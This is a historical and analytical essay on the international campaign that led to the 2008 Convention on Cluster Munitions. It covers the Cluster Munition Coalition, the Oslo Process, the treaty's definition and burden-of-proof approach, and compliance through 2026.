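# The Campaign to Ban Cluster Munitions, 2003 to 2010, and Its Influence on Article 36

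## How the campaign against cluster munitions began, 2003 to 2006

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens and scatters many smaller explosives, called submunitions, over an area. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. The convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons, and came into force on 1 August 2010. Governments negotiated it outside the usual United Nations forum, under pressure from an alliance of non-governmental organisations, the Cluster Munition Coalition. Thomas Nash, a New Zealander, coordinated the coalition through those years. Richard Moyes, a researcher at the British organisation Landmine Action, developed much of its argument with him. In 2011 the two founded Article 36, a British organisation that later campaigned on autonomous weapons, which use sensors and software to select and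 attack targets without a person choosing each one.

John Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009) is the fullest history of the campaign and draws on some 90 interviews and his own notes. Borrie was connected to several of the participants, so where the book assigns credit, it needs checking against other accounts. He had been deputy head of the diplomatic mission where Nash got his first job, and he wrote a survey for Landmine Action in 2003. The Norwegian government, which led the push for the treaty, paid for the book.

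### The weapon and its two harms

An American CBU-87 bomb opens in the air and releases 202 submunitions, each of which is meant to explode on impact and throw out metal fragments. On the ground, one launcher of the Multiple Launch Rocket System holds twelve rockets with 644 submunitions each, and a single volley can spread more than 7,200 of them over 200,000 square metres. Cold War planners wanted these weapons for use against massed tanks and infantry. In *Cluster Munitions*, Steve Goose (2004), Human Rights Watch's arms director, explained that armies still valued them because they work against targets that move or whose exact position is unknown.

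Cluster munitions endanger civilians during an attack because the submunitions are not aimed individually, which puts everyone inside the area at risk, and because the container itself can miss its target. On 7 May 1999, NATO aircraft attacking the airport at Niš, in Serbia, scattered submunitions around the city hospital and a residential suburb, killing 14 civilians.

The other harm comes later, from submunitions that did not explode. The share that fails to explode is called the failure rate, and the causes are often simple. In a common ground-launched type, a ribbon steadies the falling submunition and, by spinning, arms the fuze. If a branch catches the ribbon, or the submunition lands at an angle, it may not explode, and an armed one takes less force to set off than most mines. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspections of former Iraqi positions suggested failure rates of 20 to 40 percent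 in some places for one older American model. By the Red Cross's count, submunitions killed 61 people in Grimsby, an English port that German aircraft bombed in 1943, and 47 of them died after the raid. Nobody knows how many unexploded submunitions American bombing left in Laos between 1964 and 1973. Goose cites a Red Cross estimate of 9 to 27 million still there, while Borrie cites the Laotian clearance programme's estimate that there were originally about 78 million.

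Better fuzes could in principle reduce the harm that unexploded submunitions cause after an attack, but they do not protect people during the attack. Much of the disagreement within the campaign was about how much this should matter.

### The landmine precedent

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already forbids indiscriminate attacks and attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain. In 1974 Sweden and six other states proposed also prohibiting anti-personnel cluster weapons by name. The United States and several European governments objected. The talks ended in 1980 with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which had protocols on undetectable fragments, mines and incendiary weapons, but none on cluster munitions. Its members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so one unwilling state can block a new rule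 or even the start of a negotiation.

Campaigners had seen governments bypass the CCW before, to ban anti-personnel mines. In 1996 the CCW's members agreed new rules on landmines with so many exceptions and delays that the Red Cross called them "woefully inadequate". That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged willing governments to negotiate a complete ban within a year, outside the CCW. They finished in Oslo in September 1997. The United States sought exceptions there but withdrew its proposals for lack of support, and the other governments adopted the treaty anyway. Non-governmental organisations had supplied much of the evidence from the field, and their alliance, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, received the Nobel Peace Prize.

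For a time, the campaign against landmines took priority over work on cluster munitions. At a meeting in Washington in March 1997, Human Rights Watch argued that the mine treaty had to come first and that asking for a cluster munition ban as well could endanger it. Titus Peachey attended for the Mennonite Central Committee, a pacifist relief agency with long experience in the bombed villages of Laos. He had hoped for restrictions on both weapons but was in a small minority.

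### Dublin and The Hague

The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq renewed attention to cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch reported that American aircraft dropped about 1,228 cluster bombs, containing 248,056 submunitions, on Afghanistan between October 2001 and March 2002. The submunition total is exactly 202 per bomb, so it was calculated from each bomb's load rather than counted on the ground. Cluster bombs made up about 5 percent of the bombs dropped. Researchers who visited only part of the country confirmed at least 25 civilian deaths during strikes. They calculated that a 5 percent failure rate, which they considered conservative, would have left more than 12,400 live submunitions. By November 2002, unexploded submunitions had killed or injured at least 127 civilians and two deminers. Before the invasion of Iraq, Human Rights Watch warned of the consequences of using cluster munitions there.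 American and British forces then used nearly 13,000 of them, containing 1.8 to 2 million submunitions, in three weeks of March and April 2003.

Later that April governments and campaigners met at Dublin Castle to discuss "explosive remnants of war", the diplomats' term for all munitions left behind after fighting. An Irish journalist, Richard Downes, told them how an American rocket barrage outside Baghdad had narrowly missed him. Landmine Action chaired a smaller meeting alongside the conference, where about ten organisations concluded that protesting afresh at each new war was not working and agreed to set up a permanent body. The landmine campaign was the obvious organisation to take on the work, but Goose and Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada, who both helped to steer it, feared that a second weapon would split its attention while the mine treaty still needed work. The founders called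 the new body a coalition because "campaign" would have implied that many organisations were working on it every day, which they could not promise.

The Cluster Munition Coalition launched in The Hague on 13 November 2003 with the backing of 85 organisations from 42 countries. The Dutch foreign minister, Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, had put up €100,000 to help, and then told the meeting that "the world needs better cluster bombs". The coalition's call had three parts:

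- a halt to making, trading and using cluster munitions "until their humanitarian problems have been resolved";
- more resources for the people and communities living with unexploded munitions;
- a special responsibility, for those who use such weapons, to clear them, warn civilians and help victims.

The campaign's founders called for a moratorium on cluster munitions and avoided asking for a ban. The word "until" in their call left open the possibility that someone would one day make an acceptable cluster munition. AFP nonetheless headlined its 2003 report *Global campaign launched to ban cluster bombs*.

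Fifteen days later the CCW's members adopted Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war. It requires states to clear such remnants from territory they control, and requires those who fired the munitions to help with clearance elsewhere. The protocol covers only the aftermath of fighting and has no rule on where forces may use cluster munitions. Its advice on making munitions more reliable is voluntary; negotiators had dropped a 99 percent reliability standard from an earlier draft. Its provisions for places already contaminated, such as Laos, are also voluntary. Several European governments, with Canada, Mexico and New Zealand, wanted to negotiate on submunitions themselves next. China, Pakistan, Russia and the United States opposed this.

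Governments had now largely granted what the coalition asked on clearance and assistance, as its leading members had expected. Almost the only demand left in its call was a moratorium, which those members understood in different ways.

### Nash, Moyes and the survey

Nash was 21 when New Zealand's disarmament mission in Geneva hired him in late 2000, mainly because he spoke French. He attended meetings of the mine treaty, where delegates concentrated on practical work, and of the CCW, where the large military powers determined how fast the talks moved. In December 2002 he followed his fiancée to Ottawa, where he worked briefly in the Canadian foreign ministry's mine treaty unit. He began working part-time for Mines Action Canada in mid-2003 and took over its work on cluster munitions in March 2004.

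Landmine Action would have been a natural choice to run the coalition but had no money for it. Mines Action Canada had some, so the daily work fell to Nash. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Campaigners grateful to outgoing CMC coordinator* (2011) dates his leadership from 2004. Borrie gives a more exact account, in which Nash gradually took on the work after March and the steering committee made him interim coordinator in November.

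Moyes had worked in Cambodia, Sri Lanka and elsewhere for the Mines Advisory Group, a British demining organisation. In 2004 he published a study of why Cambodians deliberately handle live ordnance, and joined Landmine Action as a policy researcher. There he led the research for a global survey of explosive remnants of war and anti-vehicle mines. Nash was working on the same survey from Ottawa, and the two got to know each other by telephone and e-mail as they gathered what was known about each conflict. Comparing the conflicts led Moyes to suspect that the low failure rates quoted by manufacturers and governments would prove wrong if examined closely, a suspicion that became important later.

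Borrie describes 2004 and 2005 as wilderness years for the coalition. No government was leading on the issue, money was short, and the experienced people on the steering committee also had to look after the mine treaty. The lack of direction gave two newcomers unusual freedom. Brian Rappert, an American academic working in Britain on the ethics of weapons, helped them develop their ideas. Nash had come to see the coalition's call as an obstacle, because neither governments nor prospective members could tell from it what the coalition wanted.

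### Moratorium or ban

Goose made the fullest case for stopping at a moratorium. He argued that soldiers and civilians alike can set off anti-personnel mines, so no army can use them lawfully among people, whereas an army can fire cluster munitions at a military target with no civilians nearby. In his view, existing law therefore did not justify a blanket prohibition, although Human Rights Watch held that any cluster strike in a populated area should count as disproportionate unless the attacker could show otherwise. Goose wanted campaigners to list the "worst offenders" among existing models and press for rules on targeting and reliability. He also saw allies in the military, since the American Third Infantry Division had classed its submunition-filled shells among the "losers" of the war after the invasion of Iraq.

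Mines Action Canada had favoured a moratorium since 2001 and was also trying to identify the worst models. Others on the steering committee liked the vagueness of the call because it let them talk to governments that would have been scared off by a demand for a ban. An American veterans' organisation prominent in the landmine campaign had gone further in 2001, arguing that a ban would not reduce civilian casualties because armies would buy more large single warheads instead.

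Goose had doubts about his own side's remedies. He questioned whether weapons that were reliable in tests would be as reliable in sand, soft ground and trees, and he noted that Russia and China said they could not afford better fuzes for all their stocks. Rae McGrath, the founder of the Mines Advisory Group, had similar doubts but drew the opposite conclusion. Nash had asked him to address diplomats at the CCW, and to prepare, McGrath circulated an eleven-page paper among the campaigners in October 2004.

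McGrath argued first that the major powers had used cluster munitions for decades without trying to reduce the failure rate. He paraphrased their attitude as "so ten per cent fail, we'll drop ten per cent more". Second, he argued that nobody had evidence that self-destruct mechanisms would much reduce what was left on the ground, and that campaigners had no reason to trust these devices more than they had trusted the "smart mines" of the 1990s. Third, he argued that a cluster munition that never failed would still be indiscriminate because of the area it strikes. If that is true, failure rates hardly matter, but Human Rights Watch had an answer, which was that a strike far from any civilian could be lawful. McGrath's first argument was stronger, since the armies with that record were the ones asking to be trusted with a restricted weapon.

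On 11 November 2004 he put the case to a packed room of CCW delegates, called their forum a "diplomatic charade" and said civil society should take the issue elsewhere. Borrie finds little evidence that the paper influenced the steering committee, but the talk influenced Nash, who was chairing, and Moyes, who was in the audience. Both were already beginning to think that the coalition should criticize the weapon for its effects during a strike, because otherwise governments could keep promising better bombs indefinitely.

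Nash gave a slightly different account in an article for *Cluster Munitions* (2006), an issue of the journal of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. He attributed the sharper position to the shortcomings of Protocol V and to research, including the survey, that distinguished cluster munitions from other unexploded ordnance. His article does not mention McGrath. The two accounts can both be true, but the 2004 paper, which Borrie quotes at length, is better evidence of who argued what and when. Nash was also writing as coordinator and had reason to play down disagreement among members.

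Handicap International, which worked with people injured by mines and submunitions, called for a global ban on 2 February 2005. According to Nash's article, Stan Brabant, the head of its Belgian policy unit, said some field staff had threatened to resign if the organization called for anything less. The coalition said publicly that a ban and a moratorium were compatible, since a ban was one way of resolving the humanitarian problems.

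Neither Nash nor Moyes was the first to call for a ban. Sweden and its partners had proposed one in 1974, and the Mennonites had supported one for years before the coalition existed. Human Rights Watch had led the call for a moratorium in 1999. McGrath had also asked only for a moratorium in 2000, but he was arguing for prohibition by October 2004, and Handicap International adopted that position four months later. Landmine Action, Moyes's employer, did not ask British parliamentarians for a ban until February 2006, and the coalition as a whole did not call for one until 2007. Nash and Moyes pressed the argument from inside the coalition, Nash as its coordinator and Moyes as a researcher. *Out of Balance*, a 2005 report on British policy that Moyes edited, came out of that work. Goose deserves credit for persuading impatient colleagues not to abandon the CCW before its review conference in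 November 2006, so that if it failed, everyone would see the failure. In March of that year, Human Rights Watch (2006) was still urging CCW members to turn their work to cluster munitions.

### Belgium's law

Belgium was the first country to ban cluster munitions, though few people in Geneva were watching it. It had also been the first to outlaw anti-personnel mines, in 1995, and many of its parliamentarians were proud of that. In April 2005 Handicap International's Belgian section and two partners held briefings on the banks and companies behind cluster munitions. A week later a Socialist senator, Philippe Mahoux, introduced a bill. It used a loose French term meaning "fragmentation bombs", so Brabant and Kevin Bryant, a former British army engineer who had survived a landmine, supplied a definition based on submunitions. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in July.

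The bill was harder to pass in the lower house. Arms companies warned of lost jobs in Wallonia and asked for an exemption for weapons with fewer than ten submunitions and a failure rate below 1 percent. An industry representative also tried to exploit the split among campaigners by using Human Rights Watch's more cautious position against Handicap International. Handicap International took journalists to Kosovo to see the weapon's effects, and its petition grew to 300,000 signatures. Nash's coalition had its members around the world write to Belgian legislators. The exemption failed, and on 16 February 2006 the house adopted the bill by 112 votes to 2, with 22 abstentions, a week after workers from one of the companies had demonstrated against it.

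A week after the vote, the leaders of the four largest parties introduced a second bill to narrow the first, and parliament passed it in May. It exempts submunitions that do not explode, such as those for smoke or electronic countermeasures. It also exempts systems whose munitions serve only to destroy armoured vehicles, if they cannot saturate an area indiscriminately, their trajectory and destination are controlled, and a person's presence or touch cannot set them off. Nash, in an article in UNIDIR, described these as individually guided weapons that "cannot leave unexploded ordnance", a stricter test than the law contains. Margarita Petrova (2007), in *Small States and New Norms of Warfare*, credits Belgium with a leading role on both landmines and cluster munitions. But in a passage that Borrie quotes, she attributes the agreement to the exemption's vagueness, which let the campaigners,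 the unions, the arms companies and the military each interpret it as they liked.

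## How the Oslo Process produced a treaty, 2006 to 2010

Norway's government wanted a ban on cluster munitions before the Cluster Munition Coalition asked for one. The Labour, Socialist Left and Centre parties took office under Jens Stoltenberg in October 2005 with a joint platform that promised to work for an international prohibition. Norwegian People's Aid, a member of the Cluster Munition Coalition, had lobbied for this in Norway. In June 2006 the government suspended the use of its own stocks while it tested them. It had no obvious forum for pursuing a ban, because governments were discussing these weapons only in the CCW, where any of the large military powers could block one.

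### Lebanon and the failure in Geneva

The war between Israel and Hezbollah began in July 2006. Kevin Riordan, a New Zealand military judge, writes in *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2014), a legal note for the United Nations, that up to 4 million submunitions landed in Lebanon and fewer in northern Israel. Many thousands did not explode and lay in farmland, schools and markets. Jan Egeland, the Norwegian who then headed the UN's humanitarian office, said that 90 percent of the strikes came in the last three days, when a ceasefire was already in sight. Riordan thinks the war by itself changed many governments' minds, since neither existing law nor the weapons' supposed reliability had protected anyone. That helps to explain why so many governments were ready to follow Norway, but not why Norway led, because Stoltenberg's government had made its promise nine months before the war.

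The CCW's members held their review conference in Geneva from 7 to 17 November 2006. This was the test Goose had asked campaigners to wait for. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, asked for rules that would reduce the harm immediately and eventually end it, and several governments wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012) records that the members agreed only to hold a meeting of experts on how existing law applied. On the last day, Norway announced that it would call its own conference outside the CCW to start work on a ban.

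### Who did what

Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See, known as the Core Group, steered what became the Oslo Process. They wrote the drafts and circulated them before the conferences, and all except the Holy See hosted at least one meeting. Nash's coalition lobbied governments in their capitals and at the conferences, and tried to influence public opinion at home. Handicap International brought survivors into the campaign as "Ban Advocates". The Red Cross contributed legal and technical expertise, and in April 2007 it gathered government and independent specialists at Montreux to examine the weapons in detail. UN agencies supplied evidence from clearance work. Norway and other governments paid for independent research. Borrie, whose own book Norway funded, considers this research important in changing how governments discussed the weapon.

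The political scientist Matthew Bolton and Nash generalised from this arrangement in *The Role of Middle Power–NGO Coalitions in Global Policy* (2010), an article in *Global Policy*. They argued that campaigners can change international rules against the wishes of the great powers if they work with middle-sized states, which, unlike campaigners, can call conferences and sign treaties. The cluster munition case fits the argument well, but Nash was explaining his own success, and the article appeared before the treaty came into force, too early to show whether it would restrain the states that stayed out. The middle power was also more than a year ahead of the campaign on the central demand.

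### From Oslo to Dublin

The main conferences followed one another quickly:

| Conference | States | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo, 22–23 February 2007 | 49 took part | 46 endorsed a declaration promising a treaty by the end of 2008 |
| Lima, 23–25 May 2007 | 67 took part | Discussed the Core Group's first text |
| Vienna, 5–7 December 2007 | 138 took part | Discussed a revised text |
| Wellington, 18–22 February 2008 | 82 endorsed the declaration | Sent the draft convention on to Dublin |
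| Dublin, 19–30 May 2008 | 107 took part | Adopted the convention by acclamation |
| Oslo, 3–4 December 2008 | 94 signed | Opened the convention for signature |

Norway had invited only governments that said they were willing to negotiate a binding agreement. Even so, Japan, Poland and Romania did not endorse the Oslo declaration. The 46 governments that did included Britain, France and Germany, all of which had stockpiles. They promised to prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", a phrase that left them free to disagree about which weapons to ban.

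Attendance nearly tripled between the Oslo and Vienna conferences. During that time, the organisers held regional meetings in Phnom Penh, San José and Brussels, and a meeting in Belgrade for countries contaminated by cluster munitions. Borrie first met the Serbian survivor Slađan Vučković at the Belgrade meeting. Two more regional meetings followed in spring 2008, in Livingstone, Zambia, and in Mexico City.

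Delegations at Wellington proposed many amendments, but the Core Group left its draft unchanged and collected the proposals in a separate compendium. It also made full participation in Dublin conditional on subscribing to the Wellington Declaration, which accepted the draft as the basis for negotiation. A government that wanted an exemption for its own weapons therefore had to start from a text without one and persuade the others to add it. In the CCW, the same government could have got its exemption by withholding its agreement. By May, 25 more states had subscribed to the declaration.

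The rules in Dublin allowed delegates to decide by a two-thirds vote if they could not agree. They never held a vote, but because they could, no single delegation could count on blocking the result. The deadline also put pressure on governments, since any that stalled risked being left with a treaty that others had written. The deadline also suited a campaign with little money, which could commit all its resources to fifteen months of conferences.

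The United States, Russia and China took no part in the negotiations, so nobody had to accommodate them, but none of them felt bound by the result. The end-of-May deadline also put pressure on the ban's supporters, who had to settle for what they could get by then.

The CCW's members kept discussing cluster munitions but achieved less than the Oslo Process. In November 2011 they failed to agree on a weaker protocol that the United States supported and that would have allowed many newer cluster munitions. About 50 governments objected that it would make weapons banned by the Convention on Cluster Munitions look legitimate again. Because the CCW decides by consensus, they were able to block the protocol. The same rule had protected the users of cluster munitions in 2006.

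### Britain's concession and Article 21

Britain had retired its older cluster munitions in March 2007 but went to Dublin hoping to keep two models, an artillery shell and a helicopter rocket. On 28 May 2008 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Britain would give up both, and governments that hoped for similar exemptions lost a powerful ally. The same day the conference's president, the Irish ambassador Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, put forward a complete text, and the delegates agreed to adopt it. Borrie notes that France also withdrew a weapon in connection with signing, its "Ogre" artillery shell, whose 63 submunitions had self-destruct mechanisms.

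American allies won their main concession on joint operations. Article 1 of the convention forbids members to assist anyone in doing what it prohibits. On a strict reading, a British or Canadian officer who helped plan an American operation could break the law if American aircraft then dropped cluster bombs. Article 21 therefore allows members to take part in military operations with states that might use cluster munitions. Members may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when they alone choose the munition. They must also tell governments outside the convention about their own obligations under it, encourage those governments to join, and make their best efforts to discourage use of the weapons.

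Campaigners considered Article 21 the worst part of the treaty. They feared that a member could help an ally with almost everything except the final release of the weapon, and the article does not settle whether an ally may store cluster munitions on a member's territory or ship them through it. Riordan gives the allies' defence that many states rely on the air power of others, and that troops who need that support can seldom choose which weapons are used to save them. He adds that members must apply the treaty in good faith and may not use Article 21 to get a partner to do what the treaty forbids them to do.

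The defence is convincing for soldiers under fire but much less so for shipments, where a government has weeks or months to decide. Most of the difficult cases since 2008 have involved shipments. Some American deliveries to Ukraine apparently passed through Germany, which is a party to the treaty. In August 2026 the US State Department notified Congress of a plan to move nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through private companies, some of them Bulgarian. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) points out that Bulgaria is also a party.

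Campaigners later made use of the other half of Article 21, the duty to discourage the use of cluster munitions. In 2015 the convention's members agreed on a plan in Dubrovnik that included "condemning any instances of documented use by any actor". Article 36's *Condemning use*, a policy note from Nash and Moyes's organisation, argued that this put the duty into practice. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic (2022) traced similar language to the members' 2011 meeting in Beirut. Some allies were uncomfortable with it, and Article 36's *Preventing human suffering from cluster bombs* criticised "bizarre and isolated legal contortions" by Britain, Australia and Canada, adding Lithuania in brackets. When Washington decided in July 2023 to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that his country discouraged their use, but the shipments went ahead.

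### Clearing the ground and helping survivors

Besides banning use, the convention requires members to destroy their stockpiles within eight years and clear contaminated land within ten, though they can ask for extensions. A member must clear the land it controls, even if someone else dropped the bombs. Those who dropped them before the treaty came into force are only "strongly encouraged" to help, and Riordan writes that many affected states had hoped for more. Members able to give technical or financial help must do so.

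The treaty requires each member to provide victims with medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support, and to help survivors take part in social and economic life. Members must also consult survivors and draw up a plan and a budget. The definition of a victim includes the families and communities of those killed or injured.

Progress on these duties has been slow and depends on outside funding. According to Handicap International, only one member, Bosnia and Herzegovina, finished clearing its land between 2021 and 2026, although members released 114 square kilometres in 2025, 15 percent more than the year before. The United States never joined the convention but paid for much of this work. The US freeze on foreign aid in February 2025 disrupted clearance in several regions, and cuts by the US aid agency closed the main victim assistance project in Laos (Mines Action Canada, 2026).

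### Who the ban restrains

The convention came into force on 1 August 2010, six months after the thirtieth ratification, and its members first met in Laos that November. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *1st meeting of cluster bomb treaty closes with declaration, action plan* repeated the main objection to the treaty, that it bound only its members and that the United States, Russia, China and Israel, some of the largest stockpilers, had not joined. A harsher version is that the states that joined were those that needed the weapon least. Riordan's note lends this some support, since most of the early members had no cluster munitions.

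The treaty's members gave up more than the objection implies. Forty-two of them have destroyed their declared stockpiles, which held 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. That is about 90 times the number of submunitions American and British forces used in Iraq in 2003. Many of the weapons were old, and some states might have scrapped them anyway, but Britain and France also gave up models they still wanted in 2007.

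There is also no confirmed case of a member breaking the ban on use. It remains unclear who used cluster munitions in May 2026 in the north of Mali, which is a member. Mine Action Review considers it possible that Africa Corps, a Russian force that supports the Malian army, supplied them. If the army or Africa Corps used them, Mali would be responsible under the convention.

The reply to the objection is that a treaty with many members makes the weapon shameful even for countries that have not joined. Human Rights Watch (2015) found evidence of this in the strong reactions to new use. Riordan noted that about 130 countries had condemned Syria's use of cluster munitions, but Syria went on using them. In Scoop's *Civilian Casualties Rise, Despite Progress In Eliminating Cluster Bombs*, Mary Wareham, an editor of the coalition's annual *Cluster Munition Monitor*, pointed to the denials that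 followed attacks in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. A denial suggests that the accusation is embarrassing, but it is weak evidence of restraint because the government may have carried out the attack it denies.

American behaviour is a better test of the stigma argument, and for some years it supported that argument. After the invasion of Iraq, the only known American use of cluster munitions for well over a decade was a single missile strike in Yemen in 2009. In 2008 the Pentagon promised to stop using, after 2018, any cluster munition with a failure rate above 1 percent. Stigma was probably not the only reason for this restraint, since American forces were mostly fighting insurgents among civilians and had precision bombs. The Pentagon dropped its promise in November 2017, before the deadline. From July 2023 to October 2024 the United States made at least seven transfers of cluster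 munitions to Ukraine, according to Particle News' *new monitor report finds over 1200 civilian casualties from cluster munitions*. In December 2025 it voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention, and only Russia joined it.

The war in Ukraine has been the hardest case for the stigma argument, because both sides have used cluster munitions. These weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, up from 314 the year before, and 927 of them were in Ukraine. B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that only two years since 2010 have been worse, with a peak of 1,172 in 2022. Attacks caused 946 of the 2025 casualties, and unexploded submunitions caused the other 117. Iran, Myanmar and Thailand also used cluster munitions in 2025 or 2026, and the Thai military openly confirmed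 using them against Cambodia. The head of Cambodia's mine action centre puts the number of submunitions at 6 to 7 million, more than the highest estimate for Lebanon, but he speaks for one side of that conflict.

Production has revived as well. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to produce them for the United States. The stigma seems to have restrained governments when they had other weapons and no large war to fight, but much less when they were short of ammunition or thought their survival was at stake.

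Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 and on 6 March 2025 became the first state to leave the treaty, citing national security. Among NATO members that border Russia, only Lithuania and Norway had ever joined. Lithuania's departure supports the objection, because a member left once it decided that it might need the weapon. The coalition's director, Tamar Gabelnick, warned in the Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) of a "wider domino effect", and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states later left the landmine treaty. But no other state has left the cluster munition convention, and Vanuatu joined in September 2025, bringing the membership to 112.

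The members returned to Laos for a review conference in Vientiane from 14 to 18 September 2026. They agreed on a five-year action plan that goes further than its predecessor on environmental risks, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026). A Cambodian official quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) said that the conference had condemned any use by any party. The July draft of the political declaration, the conference presidency's *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026), contained a similar condemnation and expressed deep regret at the first withdrawal from the treaty. It did not name Lithuania, the state that had withdrawn, or any of the governments that had used the weapon.

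## How the ban was defined and who had to prove what

The convention governments adopted in Dublin bans cluster munitions as a class and lists the few weapons it excludes. A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to argue for an exclusion. Before the Oslo Process, critics usually had to prove that the harm was unacceptable while armies went on using the weapon. *Out of Balance* (Rappert 2005), a report edited by Moyes, studied how that earlier arrangement worked in Britain.

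### What Britain knew about the harm

The rule of proportionality bans attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, so whoever plans an attack has to weigh that harm against the military gain. Rappert wanted to know what British governments had used to estimate the harm. He searched Hansard, the official record of Parliament, for every mention of cluster bombs, cluster munitions or cluster weapons since January 1990. He found more than 900 entries, removed the duplicates and looked for common themes in the rest.

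British ministers repeatedly said that they had weighed the use of cluster munitions. On 7 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, told the Commons he was "confident that the right balance has been struck". Three months later an MP, Joan Ruddock, asked what reviews the ministry had made of civilian casualties from unexploded submunitions in the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan, and the armed forces minister, Adam Ingram, replied that it had made none. Yet during the Kosovo war in 1999, British aircraft had dropped 531 cluster bombs on Yugoslavia, more than half of all the munitions the Royal Air Force used there.

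Rappert also found that officials applied different standards to different evidence. They dismissed other organisations' figures on civilian harm as unproven but had no figures of their own. They had some field data on failure rates but repeated the lower rates claimed by manufacturers. The government had classed the failure rate of its air-dropped cluster bomb, the RBL755, as "unacceptable" but kept the bomb in service. A search of Hansard cannot show what the ministry knew but did not tell Parliament. This limitation hardly affects the central point, because Ingram had said that the reviews did not exist.

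The ministers' best argument was that the alternatives were worse. Without cluster munitions, Ingram said, British forces would need many more single bombs or shells to cover the same area, and each extra one might go astray. Hoon added that some of those larger bombs would also fail to explode. In *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities*, Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid answered Hoon's point by assuming the same 5 percent failure rate for both kinds of weapon. Five hundred single bombs would then leave 25 unexploded, while 500 American CBU-87 cluster bombs would leave 5,050 unexploded bomblets. Ingram's point about the danger during the attack is harder to dismiss, but he gave no figures for it.

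Lawyers disagreed about which harm an attacker had to take into account. In 2002 the British barrister Christopher Greenwood argued that an attacker had to consider the risk from unexploded submunitions only in the first hours after a strike. He thought the later risk depended on too many unknowns, such as when civilians would return and whether anyone would clear the ground. The Red Cross replied that armies now had enough experience to foresee the later risk, since people go home as soon as they can and need to fetch food and water. Rappert noticed that all of Greenwood's unknowns might reduce the danger. On Greenwood's reasoning, an attacker could ignore a risk he knew he was creating because someone else might later reduce it.

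The British defence ministry did not take Greenwood's position. Moyes (2007), in *UXO and proportionality assessments*, reported that it had told Landmine Action it already included unexploded munitions when it judged whether an attack was proportionate. When he asked how, the ministry told him in November 2007 that commanders in Iraq in 2003 had assumed a failure rate of 0.74 percent for the M85, a submunition fired by artillery. British gunners had fired 102,802 of them, mostly around Basra, so about 760 would have been left unexploded at that rate. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there, remembered finding two to four unexploded M85s for every shell, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000 in total. Even the lower figure is more than five times what the commanders had assumed, though Furunes was speaking four years later and nobody had kept systematic records.

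*Out of Balance* repeated Landmine Action's call for a moratorium, rather than a ban, and warned that the time for relying on existing law was running out. Rappert had shown that a government could claim to obey the rule of proportionality without knowing how much civilian harm it was supposed to weigh against military advantage. To argue from this to a ban, campaigners also needed the premise that if nobody knows how much harm a weapon does, its users should have to stop using it until they can show that the harm is acceptable.

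### Sorting the weapons or banning the class

One way to draft a treaty was to ban only the bad cluster munitions, usually defined as those with a failure rate above 1 percent. Human Rights Watch's *Meeting the Challenge* traces an early official version of this test to January 2001, when the US defence secretary, William Cohen, set that limit for submunitions that reached a production decision from the 2005 fiscal year onwards. Some governments in the Oslo Process wanted to exempt any submunition with a self-destruct mechanism, and others wanted to require both the mechanism and the 1 percent limit.

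The case for sorting was similar to Goose's earlier case for a moratorium. Sorting also required less of governments that had recently bought newer weapons. But under sorting, critics had to prove that a particular model failed too often, and they could seldom do that until someone had used it in a war.

In 2007, the Cluster Munition Coalition replaced its call for a moratorium with a call for a ban. Its approach was to define the whole class by how the weapon works, prohibit all of it, and make governments argue for each exclusion. A government with a new weapon could no longer rely on a lack of evidence against it, because the weapon was banned unless the government persuaded the others to exclude it.

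The precautionary principle in environmental law is similar. It allows governments to act against a serious threat before they have full scientific proof, and its stronger forms require whoever introduces a hazard to show that it is reasonably safe. The delegates in the Oslo Process structured their definition in a way that had much the same effect, though they did not formally invoke the principle. International humanitarian law works more like a comparison of harm and military gain, which a commander makes afresh for each attack. To justify a ban on those terms, critics would have had to show that the harm outweighed the gain across all the situations in which an army might use the weapon.

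Rappert and Moyes centred their 2009 analysis of the treaty on the burden of proof. The political scientist Elvira Rosert objected that they had made the campaign's use of it sound unique, and a journal printed her letter and their reply together as *Correspondence* (2009). She pointed out that campaigners against landmines had also shifted the burden, and had even made armies defend the military usefulness of mines, which the campaign against cluster munitions seldom needed to do. Rappert and Moyes accepted that such shifts are common but answered that the landmine campaigners had not used theirs so explicitly or built it into the negotiations. This claim is narrower and better than the one Rosert attacked, and it limits what was new to the way the definition was drafted.

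### "Unacceptable harm"

In Oslo in February 2007, governments promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", wording that meant they did not have to choose between the two approaches. Britain could read it as a ban on only those cluster munitions that cause such harm, while campaigners could read it as a description of cluster munitions in general. The ambiguity helped the campaign because it brought governments with large stockpiles into a process with a deadline before they knew which weapons they would lose.

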